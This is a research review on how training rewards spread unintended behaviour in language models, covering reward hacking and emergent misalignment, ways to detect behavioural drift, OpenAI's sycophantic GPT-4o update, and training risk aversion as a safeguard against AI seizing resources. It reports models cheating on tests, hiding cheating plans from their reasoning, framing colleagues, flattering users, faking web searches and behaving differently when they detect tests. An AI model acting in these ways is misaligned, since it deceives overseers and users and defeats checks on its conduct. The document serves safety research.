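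A likely reason is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. If c is the reasoning and a is the final code, the quantity that the penalty averages has two parts:

log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) = [log π(c|x) − log π₀(c|x)] + [log π(a|x, c) − log π₀(a|x, c)]

The reward for passing the tests depends on a. If the model can write the exploit without first reasoning about it, unusual reasoning earns nothing extra and still costs something. Suppose the original model would begin its reasoning with a plan to cheat once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained model does so half the time. With β at 0.02, that opening costs

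0.02 · ln(0.5/0.0001) ≈ 0.17

This is small compared with the reward of 4 for passing the tests. But if the plan doesn't help the model pass, no gain offsets the penalty, so training can remove the plan while keeping the exploit.

The team tested this by applying the penalty only to the final code. Unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, so penalising the reasoning explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. When they kept the full penalty and added a small second penalty for unfaithful reasoning, the reasoning was almost always faithful.

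The formula for the ideal policy complicates this explanation. Open and silent cheating earn the same reward, so under that formula training would not change the ratio between them. A penalty should therefore favour silent cheating only if it was already more common in the original model, or if real training departs from the ideal. UK AISI present their explanation as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the ratio in the original model.

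How a model reasons about cheating may also affect how far the misconduct spreads. Models that reasoned openly about the exploits had about three times the misalignment rate of those that hid them. When a model plans to cheat in its reply and succeeds, training reinforces both the plan and the exploit. A model that cheats silently gets less practice writing about cheating. It might also hide its misaligned motives during the tests, so the lower rate could be partly a measurement error.

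Open reasoning about cheating isn't enough to cause broad misalignment, though. When Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS without a penalty, it often planned its cheating in plain words, but its conduct elsewhere hardly changed.

### Character, tactics or too little training

Golechha and colleagues think emergent misalignment happens when a model generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. To do that, the model would have to associate cheating with bad conduct and treat the conduct as its own. They suspect that both associations are weaker in open models, many of which can't reliably give their own name, than in Claude. Readers of Yudelson and Ivanov's post similarly suggested that Claude models may behave more like one character across different situations. Misconduct in one situation would then be stronger evidence of how they behave in others.

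This account explains why emergent misalignment is stronger in some models than in others, but it does not easily explain the results for Yudelson and Ivanov's two models. Both became misaligned after SFT on insecure code, so both have a bad character that training can bring out. Reinforcement learning may still affect them differently from SFT, because it starts from the model's own replies. If the model cheats in the course of otherwise normal work, the reward may never favour a malicious character.

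Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to change the models' character directly. Partway through training, they added a prompt that called cheating unsafe and unacceptable, on the theory that a model that kept cheating would learn to see itself as bad. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered. About 50 steps later, the scores for wider misalignment had hardly changed. But the models never mentioned the prompt in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it, which would make this a weak test of the theory.

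Training on documents about reward hacking could help create the link between cheating and bad character. A model trained on thousands of such documents may come to treat reward hacking as a single trait, and perhaps as a trait of untrustworthy systems. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this plausible, since their models were not trained on such documents. The Olmo results give it mixed support. The 7B model had a much higher overall score with documents than with prompts, but the 32B model's scores were almost the same. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment with prompts alone, although a prompt that describes the exploits and forbids them may teach the model that using them is wrong.

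Models can learn to cheat from much less exposure than a collection of documents. *Countdown-Code*, a study of small tasks that a model can either solve or cheat on, found that models learned to cheat when cheating examples made up just 1% of the SFT data. Later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. So a developer who supplies no documents or hints may still start from a model that has learned something about cheating. This could be true of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS, which had already gone through post-training and found exploits far more easily than Claude reportedly did.

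Yudelson and Ivanov favour the explanation that their models learned a set of tactics rather than a general desire for reward. A general desire should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be manipulated. Instead, the models cheated readily on tasks similar to those in training but often missed obvious opportunities elsewhere. In a maze task, for example, they rarely looked for the file that contained the scoring rule, though they found and exploited it when they did. In other tasks they tried only the first exploit they came up with.

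Tactics learned in one task can still transfer to some others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit loopholes in four kinds of training game. One game rewarded models for claiming that their answers were correct, with only occasional checks. Exploits learned in one game generally transferred to other games or helped models discover new exploits faster, and a model fine-tuned on a cheating model's outputs also cheated more. Like Yudelson and Ivanov's findings, these results show misconduct spreading to other opportunities for cheating, but they are not evidence of malice towards users in ordinary conversation.

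More varied exploits could either increase or reduce misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expected an increase, because a model that can't memorise a few tricks might have to learn a general tendency to seek reward. Yudelson and Ivanov used varied exploits and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model may more easily form an identity around a single repeated trick, while many different tricks remain separate skills. However, they doubt their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's, so variety alone probably doesn't explain the strong effect MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

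Too little training is the hardest explanation to rule out. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, emergent misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments it increased as reinforcement learning continued. Golechha and colleagues mostly tested their models just after cheating had peaked, so longer training might have produced more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble training Kimi, and had to discard the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model had started to produce random tokens. But by then GPT-OSS was often cheating on a wide range of tasks. If cheating by itself were enough to change a model's character, some sign of that should already have appeared.

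The published record may also make the broad effect look more common than it is. In a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, one reader said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating had failed and gone unpublished. This is hearsay, but it fits the results on open models better than the idea that cheating reliably makes a model malicious. The evidence better supports the expectation that rewarding cheating leads to more cheating on similar tasks. In the o3-mini comparison, there was also some deception in similar settings. Broad misalignment seems to require something more, which could be the model's character, what it has read about cheating, or both. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that good conduct can also spread when beneficial traits are rewarded, so these experiments don't show that bad conduct spreads especially easily.

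## How policy bleed and format leakage are detected

Several disputes about drift remain unresolved because the experiments lack a clean comparison. OpenAI published no run without the Nerdy reward, and in one of the cheating experiments the control run had a KL penalty that the other runs lacked. Detecting drift requires both a suitable comparison and enough outputs to reveal a habit that may appear in one reply in a hundred or much less often.

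### Before, after and a control run

The basic design measures one behaviour in a trained and an untrained context, before and after training. A control run then repeats the training without the reward under study. Take again the developer who rewards jokes under a "playful companion" setting. In this invented example, the table gives the share of replies that contain a joke:

| Context | Before training | After training with the reward | After the control run |
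|---|---|---|---|
| Playful setting (trained) | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Ordinary requests (untrained) | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |

Jokes in ordinary replies rose by 3 percentage points, but 0.5 points of that happened without the reward, which leaves an excess of 2.5 points. The shifts in log-odds are

- ordinary requests, with the reward: 1.42
- ordinary requests, control run: 0.41
- playful setting, with the reward: 3.49
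- playful setting, control run: 0

The excess on ordinary requests is therefore about 1.0, compared with 3.5 in the playful setting. The bleed share is the first divided by the second, or about 0.29. In the toy model of shared and context-specific parameters, this corresponds to a context signal s of about 1.6. Without the control run, the developer would have calculated 1.42/3.49 ≈ 0.41 and overestimated the spread caused by the reward by about 40%.

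In percentage points the share is much smaller, 2.5/38 or about 0.07. Log-odds are better for studying how training spreads a habit, because they put common and rare behaviours on one scale. Percentage points are closer to what users will notice. The share is unreliable if the reward barely changed behaviour in the trained context, because the denominator is then mostly noise. It can also be negative, as when Barzdukas and colleagues' model became more accurate under one label and less accurate under the other.

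A useful control run for reinforcement learning removes only the reward for jokes and keeps the others, such as those for correct answers. If jokes were all that the developer rewarded, removing that reward would leave GRPO with no training signal, and the model would learn nothing. Shuffling the scores at random among the rollouts for each prompt would instead keep the training going without favouring jokes.

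A control run can double the cost of an experiment, and many studies only compare models before and after training. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Ignoring direction, the average change was 1.53 percentage points after RLVR and 4.96 after SFT. If direction had been counted, the SFT changes would largely have cancelled out, because they were split almost evenly between improvements and declines. Since both methods trained on the same tasks, the comparison is better evidence about the choice of method than about the effect of rewarding correct answers.

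### How many outputs a rare habit needs

If a habit appears in an output with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases in N outputs is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so finding no cases in 3,000 outputs puts an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate, with 95% confidence. A habit just under that limit would still appear almost a thousand times in a million outputs, on average.

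Comparing two rates takes more data than ruling out a high one. Suppose the developer samples 1,000 ordinary replies from each trained model and finds 40 jokes in one set and 15 in the other. Both runs started from the same model, so the starting rate cancels out, and the standard error of the excess in log-odds is

√(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/15 + 1/985) ≈ 0.31

The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the bleed share could be from 0.12 to 0.46, even ignoring the smaller uncertainty about the trained context. With 10,000 replies from each model, the range narrows to 0.23–0.34.

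Even these intervals are too narrow if the replies come from only a few prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. They also leave out the randomness of training. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, two document runs of the same small model differed by 26 points in how often they framed a colleague, which sampling more replies from one run would not have revealed.

A count of zero causes a further problem, because its log-odds are infinite. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating a rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases in a sample of N. This correction can make weak evidence look strong. If a word never appears in 3,000 replies before training and appears in three of 3,000 afterwards, the estimate rises sevenfold. Yet if the true rate had not changed, three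 occurrences would all fall in the second sample one time in eight.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate small probabilities in stages. They score the replies to a sample of prompts, keep the prompts with the most extreme scores, generate variations that score at least as high, and repeat. If three stages each keep 10% of the prompts and 20% of the last sample reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ · 0.2 = 0.02%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models produce extremely long replies.

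The method needs a score with intermediate values, such as length, so it doesn't work for a single word like "goblin", which is either present or absent. It also generates artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

A study that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one. Elcock and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, in which a behaviour counts as unchanged only if the data rule out a change of 5 points or more in either direction. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 47 passed this test after RLVR, 3 had shifted and 10 were inconclusive. After SFT, 32 passed, 18 had shifted and 10 were inconclusive. A margin of 5 points is sensible for a benchmark score near 70%, but the share of ordinary replies containing jokes could quadruple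 from 1% to 4% and still count as unchanged.

Testing many habits creates the opposite risk. If a developer tests 200 habits at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, about ten will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each habit would need a p-value below 0.00025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

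p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · q

and accepts the first k findings. With q at 0.05 and 200 tests, the tenth-smallest p-value can be as high as 0.0025. The procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted to 5%, provided the tests are independent. That suits an initial search if the developer then checks each finding on new outputs.

### Counting words and layouts

The easiest method is to count words. A program measures how often each word appears in the rewarded and control models' replies to the same untrained prompts, then ranks the words by how much their rates differ. It has to count every word to find unexpected tics, but testing 50,000 different words at a 5% significance threshold could produce up to 2,500 false alarms. Word counts also miss habits that have no fixed wording, such as a condescending tone.

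For format leakage, the developer runs a parser on answers to prompts that request no format, such as a question about dinner or a request for a condolence letter, and counts boxes, tags and headings. Some of these prompts normally lead to formatted answers, such as a list in a recipe, so the developer needs the control run to establish the normal rate. A parser finds only the patterns it was written to find, so it would catch a box around the name of a dish but miss the reasoning that Giga's assistant told customers in plain sentences.

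Measuring a habit that appears at a fixed place in the reply doesn't require sampling. With access to a model's token probabilities, a researcher can read off the probability that a reply opens with "Answer", even if it is one in a million. This is the exact rate for a given prompt, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

### Measuring distance on unrelated prompts

Developers can detect a change without knowing which habit to look for by measuring the KL divergence between the trained and original models on prompts not used in training. But a rare habit barely affects this measure, as the toy model showed, and a large value may reflect only harmless rewording. A large value is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate further, particularly if the rewarded model has moved much further from the original than the control model has.

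Token ranks can help show which words training affected. Huan and colleagues checked how highly the base model ranked each token in text written by their trained models. On mathematics, reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also shifted many words irrelevant to the task. The same comparison on recipes or letters could suggest which words to count more carefully.

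Outsiders often can't see a model's token probabilities, but they can ask it the same question many times. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, group answers with the same meaning and compare two sets of answers by their total variation distance:

D = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i in the two sets. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no answers in common. One of their tasks was to recommend a music album. They varied the prompt, but the same measure could compare a model before and after training. Questions with no right answer are a good place to look for a new preference. They acknowledge that rare answers may never appear in the sample.

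### Searching for changes that nobody predicted

Reading the training data is a poor way to decide which habits to test for. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 SFT datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined 64 datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 86% for a leading language model. The project looked for surprising cases, so people may do better with typical data.

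Ye and colleagues counted a side effect only if the trained model's score was above the 95% interval for the original model's score. A second, stronger judge then rescored the same stored replies. Rescoring helps correct for a lenient first judge, but not for a sample of replies that shows the side effect by chance, which is a concern when searching thousands of datasets.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, search the replies instead of the training data:

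1. The original and changed models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and proposes a difference between them.
3. Another language model receives this hypothesis and new answers, without knowing which model wrote each one, and scores how well each answer fits.
4. A statistical test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction decides which hypotheses to keep.

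The method was first tested on a model instructed to adopt each of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the unrelated topic groups were enough to reveal it. The next case compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On one set of prompts, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test. The other two cases involved editing a model's knowledge and making it forget material, so the method is still untested on reinforcement learning.

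It is also likely to miss rare tics. Each hypothesis receives an AUC, which is the chance that a random answer from the changed model fits it better than a random answer from the original, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no difference. Even with perfect scoring, a habit that rises from 1% to 4% of replies has an AUC of only

0.5 + (0.04 − 0.01)/2 = 0.515

In the DeepSeek comparison, the weakest differences that passed had an AUC of about 0.6, which is equivalent to a habit becoming roughly 20 percentage points more common. This method is better than a full word count at detecting a general change in manner, but worse at finding a particular word the model has started using often.

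### Auditing conversations and replaying real ones

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. Yudelson and Ivanov used one on their cheating model and found no significant change. To judge how informative such a result is, researchers need to test the auditor on a model with a known fault. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Harmon et al., 2026) describes one such test, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and checked whether auditors could find it.

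Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a larger test on 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. An auditor based on GPT-5 could send 50 prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified even the broad purpose of the training in only 39% of cases, and could describe it in detail in 1%. If an auditor that can only chat with a model finds no change, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

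Auditors can also examine a new model's replies to real users' messages. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They studied about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, which they call calculator hacking. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of the replayed conversations found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

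When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was again for calculator hacking, where replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay system and the real product. The results of web searches and other tools are especially hard to reproduce.

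Replays keep the prompts fixed. In live traffic, the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because system prompts changed. A rise in a word's frequency after a launch, like the one OpenAI found for "goblin", may therefore not be entirely due to the new model. But successive releases differ in many ways, so even a perfect replay could not show which reward caused a change.

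Researchers outside the company can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time.

### Traces inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for changes in its internal activations. Minder and colleagues gave the original and fine-tuned models 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over the texts. They translated this average into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it represented.

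The difference often revealed the subject of the training. For one model trained on false baking facts, the most similar words included "Culinary". An auditor with these results and five prompts identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the auditor with 50 prompts and no access to activations.

The method may work much less well after reinforcement learning. All 33 models had learned from narrow sets of examples, and Minder and colleagues think much of the trace is a form of overfitting to what those examples have in common. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and broad chat training left almost none. A reward that makes up 5% of a mixed training run, like the one for beneficial traits at OpenAI, might therefore leave little trace.

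If researchers know which trait to look for, they can measure it more directly. Elcock and colleagues recorded activations for contrasting examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices, and measured how far apart the two groups were before and after training. Across seven traits, changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with strengths from 0.57 to 0.95. For some traits the correlation was negative, so researchers have to check the model's behaviour to tell whether a change in distance means the trait has become stronger or weaker.

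Even a combination of tools can miss changes in a model's behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a collection of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, reports fixing a data error that had made models invent the user's next message. It then compares the replies and activations of three retrained models with those of the original. The retrained models no longer invented user messages, but they sometimes made up facts or wandered off topic. The paper cautions that these checks could not rule out subtler changes.

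### When the test setup changes the result

A trained behaviour can appear mainly when the prompt resembles those used in training, so a test with different prompts can miss it. This effect is called conditionalisation. Researchers studied it by repeating several fine-tuning experiments, including Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and capital letters. In some, they put the same irrelevant sentence before every training request, and the model then showed its new habits less, or not at all, when the sentence was absent. In others, changing from Qwen's default system prompt to "You are a helpful assistant" was enough to reduce emergent misalignment.

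The effect is hard to predict. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made the habits spread more. All of these results come from SFT, with one run per condition, but they show that a bleed share describes a particular pair of contexts and isn't a fixed property of a reward. A developer should test new tasks under the training system prompt, the training tasks under new system prompts, and new tasks under new system prompts, and report each rate separately. If the habit appears only on new tasks under the training system prompt, that prompt is probably triggering it.

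The software between the user and the model can also change the prompt. Researchers who had fine-tuned a model to write ungrammatically found errors in almost 90% of its replies through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, but only about 10% through the newer Responses interface. The difference is 4.4 in log-odds, more than the whole effect of training in the joke example. They suspect that the two interfaces add different hidden markers around the user's text, making prompts sent through Responses look different from the training prompts. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and other fine-tuned models showed smaller differences. Anyone comparing two models should at least use the same interface for both.

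A change in layout can look like a loss of ability if the parser fails to extract correct answers, as happened with Qwen3 when the parser missed correct answers in boxes. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly both before and after training, but the share of replies that the parser can read falls from 95% to 75%. If correct and incorrect answers are equally readable, the model's score drops from 76% to 60%. Reporting unreadable replies separately from wrong answers would show that the drop came from parsing failures.

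Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so a habit that is absent from a benchmark could still appear in normal use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of standard tests as tests, and 5.4% of the real conversations.

Asking a model about its habits cannot replace observing them. In one run by Golechha et al., a model gave few misaligned answers to questions about alignment but framed a colleague in most tests. Training models to explain their behaviour may make self-reports more useful. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained this way could describe shifts caused by other, simultaneous training, without new examples of correct explanations. A developer would still need to compare the explanations with the model's replies, because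 the training that shifts behaviour could in principle also affect how accurately the model describes itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

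Before release, OpenAI's update did well on the company's standard tests of behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

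The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured the update's success by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a more sycophantic model will earn more reward in training and also look better in the trial.

Testing each change separately didn't reveal the problem either. The update combined the new reward with changes to memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company published no control runs to support it. Testing the explanation would take a run with all the changes and further runs that each left one out.

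The update is better evidence about detection than about policy bleed, because the new reward came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the same setting in which the sycophancy appeared. If OpenAI's tests could miss a broad change in the setting where it applied the reward, they could more easily miss a rare habit that had spread to another setting. The company has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

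## Training a measured dislike of risk and testing it on new kinds of decision

Caution is harder to score than goblins or stray boxes, where fewer is nearly always better. A model that turns down more bets may have become better at recognising bad ones, or it may be turning down good ones too. A test can distinguish these cases only if it includes bets worth taking and the developer has decided beforehand how much risk is acceptable.

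### Why caution needs a number

General post-training seems to make models more cautious even when no one sets a target level of risk aversion. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They warn that this can discourage valuable risk-taking. But a fall in risk appetite doesn't show whether a model took too much risk before tuning or takes too little after it.

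Economists measure attitudes to risk with the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that someone considers just as good as a gamble. It equals the gamble's average payout for a risk-neutral person and is lower for a risk-averse one. An experimenter finds it by offering a series of sure amounts and noting where the person switches between the gamble and the sure amount.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured language models' attitudes to risk in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In one test, models chose between a 50% chance of 20 units of a game currency and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 units. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 units, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. Most of the newest models were close to risk-neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was extremely risk-averse, with a very high refusal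 rate.

These measurements can depend on the form of the question. Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 units when the guaranteed amounts appeared together instead of one at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves when it acts on its own.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

One certainty equivalent describes one gamble. A training target has to cover every gamble, and a utility function can do this by assigning a value to each possible outcome. The two main experiments on training risk aversion use

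u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

where x is a gain or loss in dollars. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse. For a gamble with outcome X, the certainty equivalent is

CE = −100 · ln E[exp(−0.01X)]

A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an average payout of $50. The average inside the logarithm is 0.5 · exp(−1) + 0.5 ≈ 0.684, so the flip is worth about $38 to the agent. The agent would therefore choose a sure $40 over the flip, giving up $10 of average payout for certainty.

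For a 75% chance of $600, the average is 0.75 · exp(−6) + 0.25 ≈ 0.252, so the gamble is worth about $138 to the agent. The agent therefore takes it over a sure $5, despite a one-in-four chance of getting nothing. A model that took the $5 would be too cautious to match the target.

The number 0.01 is the coefficient of risk aversion, and a larger one means more caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the following four gambles as worked examples, each compared with a sure amount. The last two columns give each gamble's certainty equivalent for the target agent and for an agent with a coefficient ten times as high.

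| Gamble | Sure alternative | Average payout | Worth at 0.01 | Worth at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $40 | $50 | $38 | $7 |
| 75% chance of $600 | $5 | $450 | $138 | $14 |
| 10% chance of $100,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $11 | $1 |
| 95% chance of $2,000 | $150 | $1,900 | $300 | $30 |

The two agents choose differently only in the last case, where the target agent gambles and the over-cautious one takes the $150. A model with ten times the intended risk aversion could therefore get a perfect score on a test made up of choices like the first three.

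The function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means the agent's choices don't depend on how much it already owns. Adding $1,000 to every outcome multiplies all the averages by the same factor, exp(−10), so their order doesn't change. Trainers can therefore work out the right choice without knowing what other resources the agent has.

CARA also limits how much a gamble can be worth. A chance p of winning a prize, and otherwise nothing, is worth at most −100 · ln(1 − p) dollars, however large the prize. A 50% chance is therefore never worth more than $69, so a CARA agent would value a coin flip for $1,000 at only 7% of the prize, compared with 38% for the $100 flip. GPT-4.1 also valued its gamble at 38% of the prize, but a match at one prize size doesn't show that it would value larger prizes as a CARA agent would.

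Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend this kind of risk aversion in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* as a protection against misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. They suggest that people could pay a risk-averse system to cooperate. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 10% chance of seizing an enormous fortune and loses nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral system would want a tenth of the fortune to give up the attempt, while a CARA system with the coefficient above would accept $11. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the plan depends on the system applying the same caution to enormous ones.

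### Training at low stakes and testing at enormous ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. The training gambles had prizes of up to $100, and the largest test prizes were far beyond the size of the world economy, a range of 98 orders of magnitude. In a note in the prompts with the largest stakes, they told the model to treat the dollar figures as representing correspondingly large amounts of resources.

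In each test question, the model took the role of an artificial agent with its own bank account and chose between gambles. The "cooperate" option was the best choice for the target CARA agent, and the "rebel" option had the higher average payout. These names refer to the deal-making proposal, but the model chose only between sums of money, and no question at these stakes involved actual rebellion.

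The experimenters compared four ways of making the model choose cautiously:

- SFT on worked answers that followed the CARA formula
- tie training, which is SFT with some questions replaced by ones where two or more options are exactly equal in value
- DPO on pairs of answers, one following the CARA formula and the other maximising the average payout
- activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone

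At the largest stakes, the untrained model cooperated about 2% of the time. The rate rose to about 70% with SFT and with tie training, 52% with DPO and 39% with steering. The team saw similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models. The conference abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat lower rates for the three training methods (65%, 67% and 46%) and reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

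Caution learned on small sums carried over only partly to enormous ones. A model that cooperates 70% of the time would make ten independent choices without rebelling only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard.

The DPO result is weaker than it looks, because a model choosing at random between two options would cooperate 50% of the time. When Dhoot and colleagues applied the same DPO recipe to Qwen3.8-27B, it cooperated between 39% and 47% of the time at three levels of stakes. On a separate test set for over-caution, its rate of correct choices fell from 68% to 58%. Both rates moved towards 50%, so the model may have become less decisive rather than more averse to risk.

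*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steered preferences transferred to tasks quite far from the choices used to find the steering pattern. This isn't a caution shift, though, because steering doesn't change the model's weights and the effect lasts only as long as someone applies the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scored properly risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or over-cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Recognising the better of two answers is easier than producing a good one. Such a model could supply the reward for reinforcement learning, but they didn't use theirs that way.

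### Distilling a written character

Dhoot and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn the same preference without seeing any questions in the test format. They wrote a constitution, a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements describing the character they wanted the model to have. One is "I am risk-averse, not timid", and others give the CARA formula with its coefficient. They made twelve versions that differed in phrasing, number of worked examples and whether they listed values along the utility curve.

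The method, on-policy distillation, uses two copies of one model. The teacher has the constitution in its system prompt, while the student has no system prompt and must learn to behave as if the constitution were there:

1. The student writes four replies to each of 32 prompts, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one.
2. The teacher reads each reply and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
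3. Training makes tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does more likely, and the others less likely.

The training set had 960 prompts on subjects from farming to legal settlements. None presented a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities. Each run lasted 500 steps and used between 24 and 31 million tokens of student text. The experimenters trained two sizes each of Qwen and Gemma, from 9 to 31 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained each model with the SFT, tie-training and DPO recipes, which do use the menu format.

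### What distillation shares with reinforcement learning

None of the methods in either study is reinforcement learning on a task reward. On-policy distillation comes closest. If c is the constitution, each token in the student's reply receives the advantage

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ|c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_T is the teacher and π is the student. If the teacher would have written a token with a probability of 60% and the student with 20%, the advantage is ln 3 ≈ +1.10. With the probabilities reversed, it is −1.10. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that training on this quantity is a policy gradient in which the teacher provides a reward for every token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise treats the method as policy optimisation with a reward derived from the teacher.

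The objective is also the usual one for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the task reward is zero, the penalty's weight β is 1, and the teacher replaces the reference model. Only the penalty remains, so the best possible student is an exact copy of the teacher.

Like GRPO, the method trains a model on its own replies, but it gives each token its own advantage instead of one for the whole reply. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that distillation needs fewer samples than reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes because this signal is denser.

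The main difference between distillation and rewarding decisions is that distillation doesn't check whether the student's decision is right. The student gets no credit for choosing the right gamble, and it can get a positive advantage for a wrong calculation if the teacher would have made the same mistake. The results therefore help to show how a trained disposition generalises, but not what a reward for cautious decisions would do.

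### New stakes and new forms of decision

Dhoot and colleagues first used the menus from the earlier benchmark, at medium, high and astronomical stakes. They then changed the form of the decision by placing the choice inside a larger task, making the model act through a software tool, replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or asking what percentage of a budget to put into a gamble.

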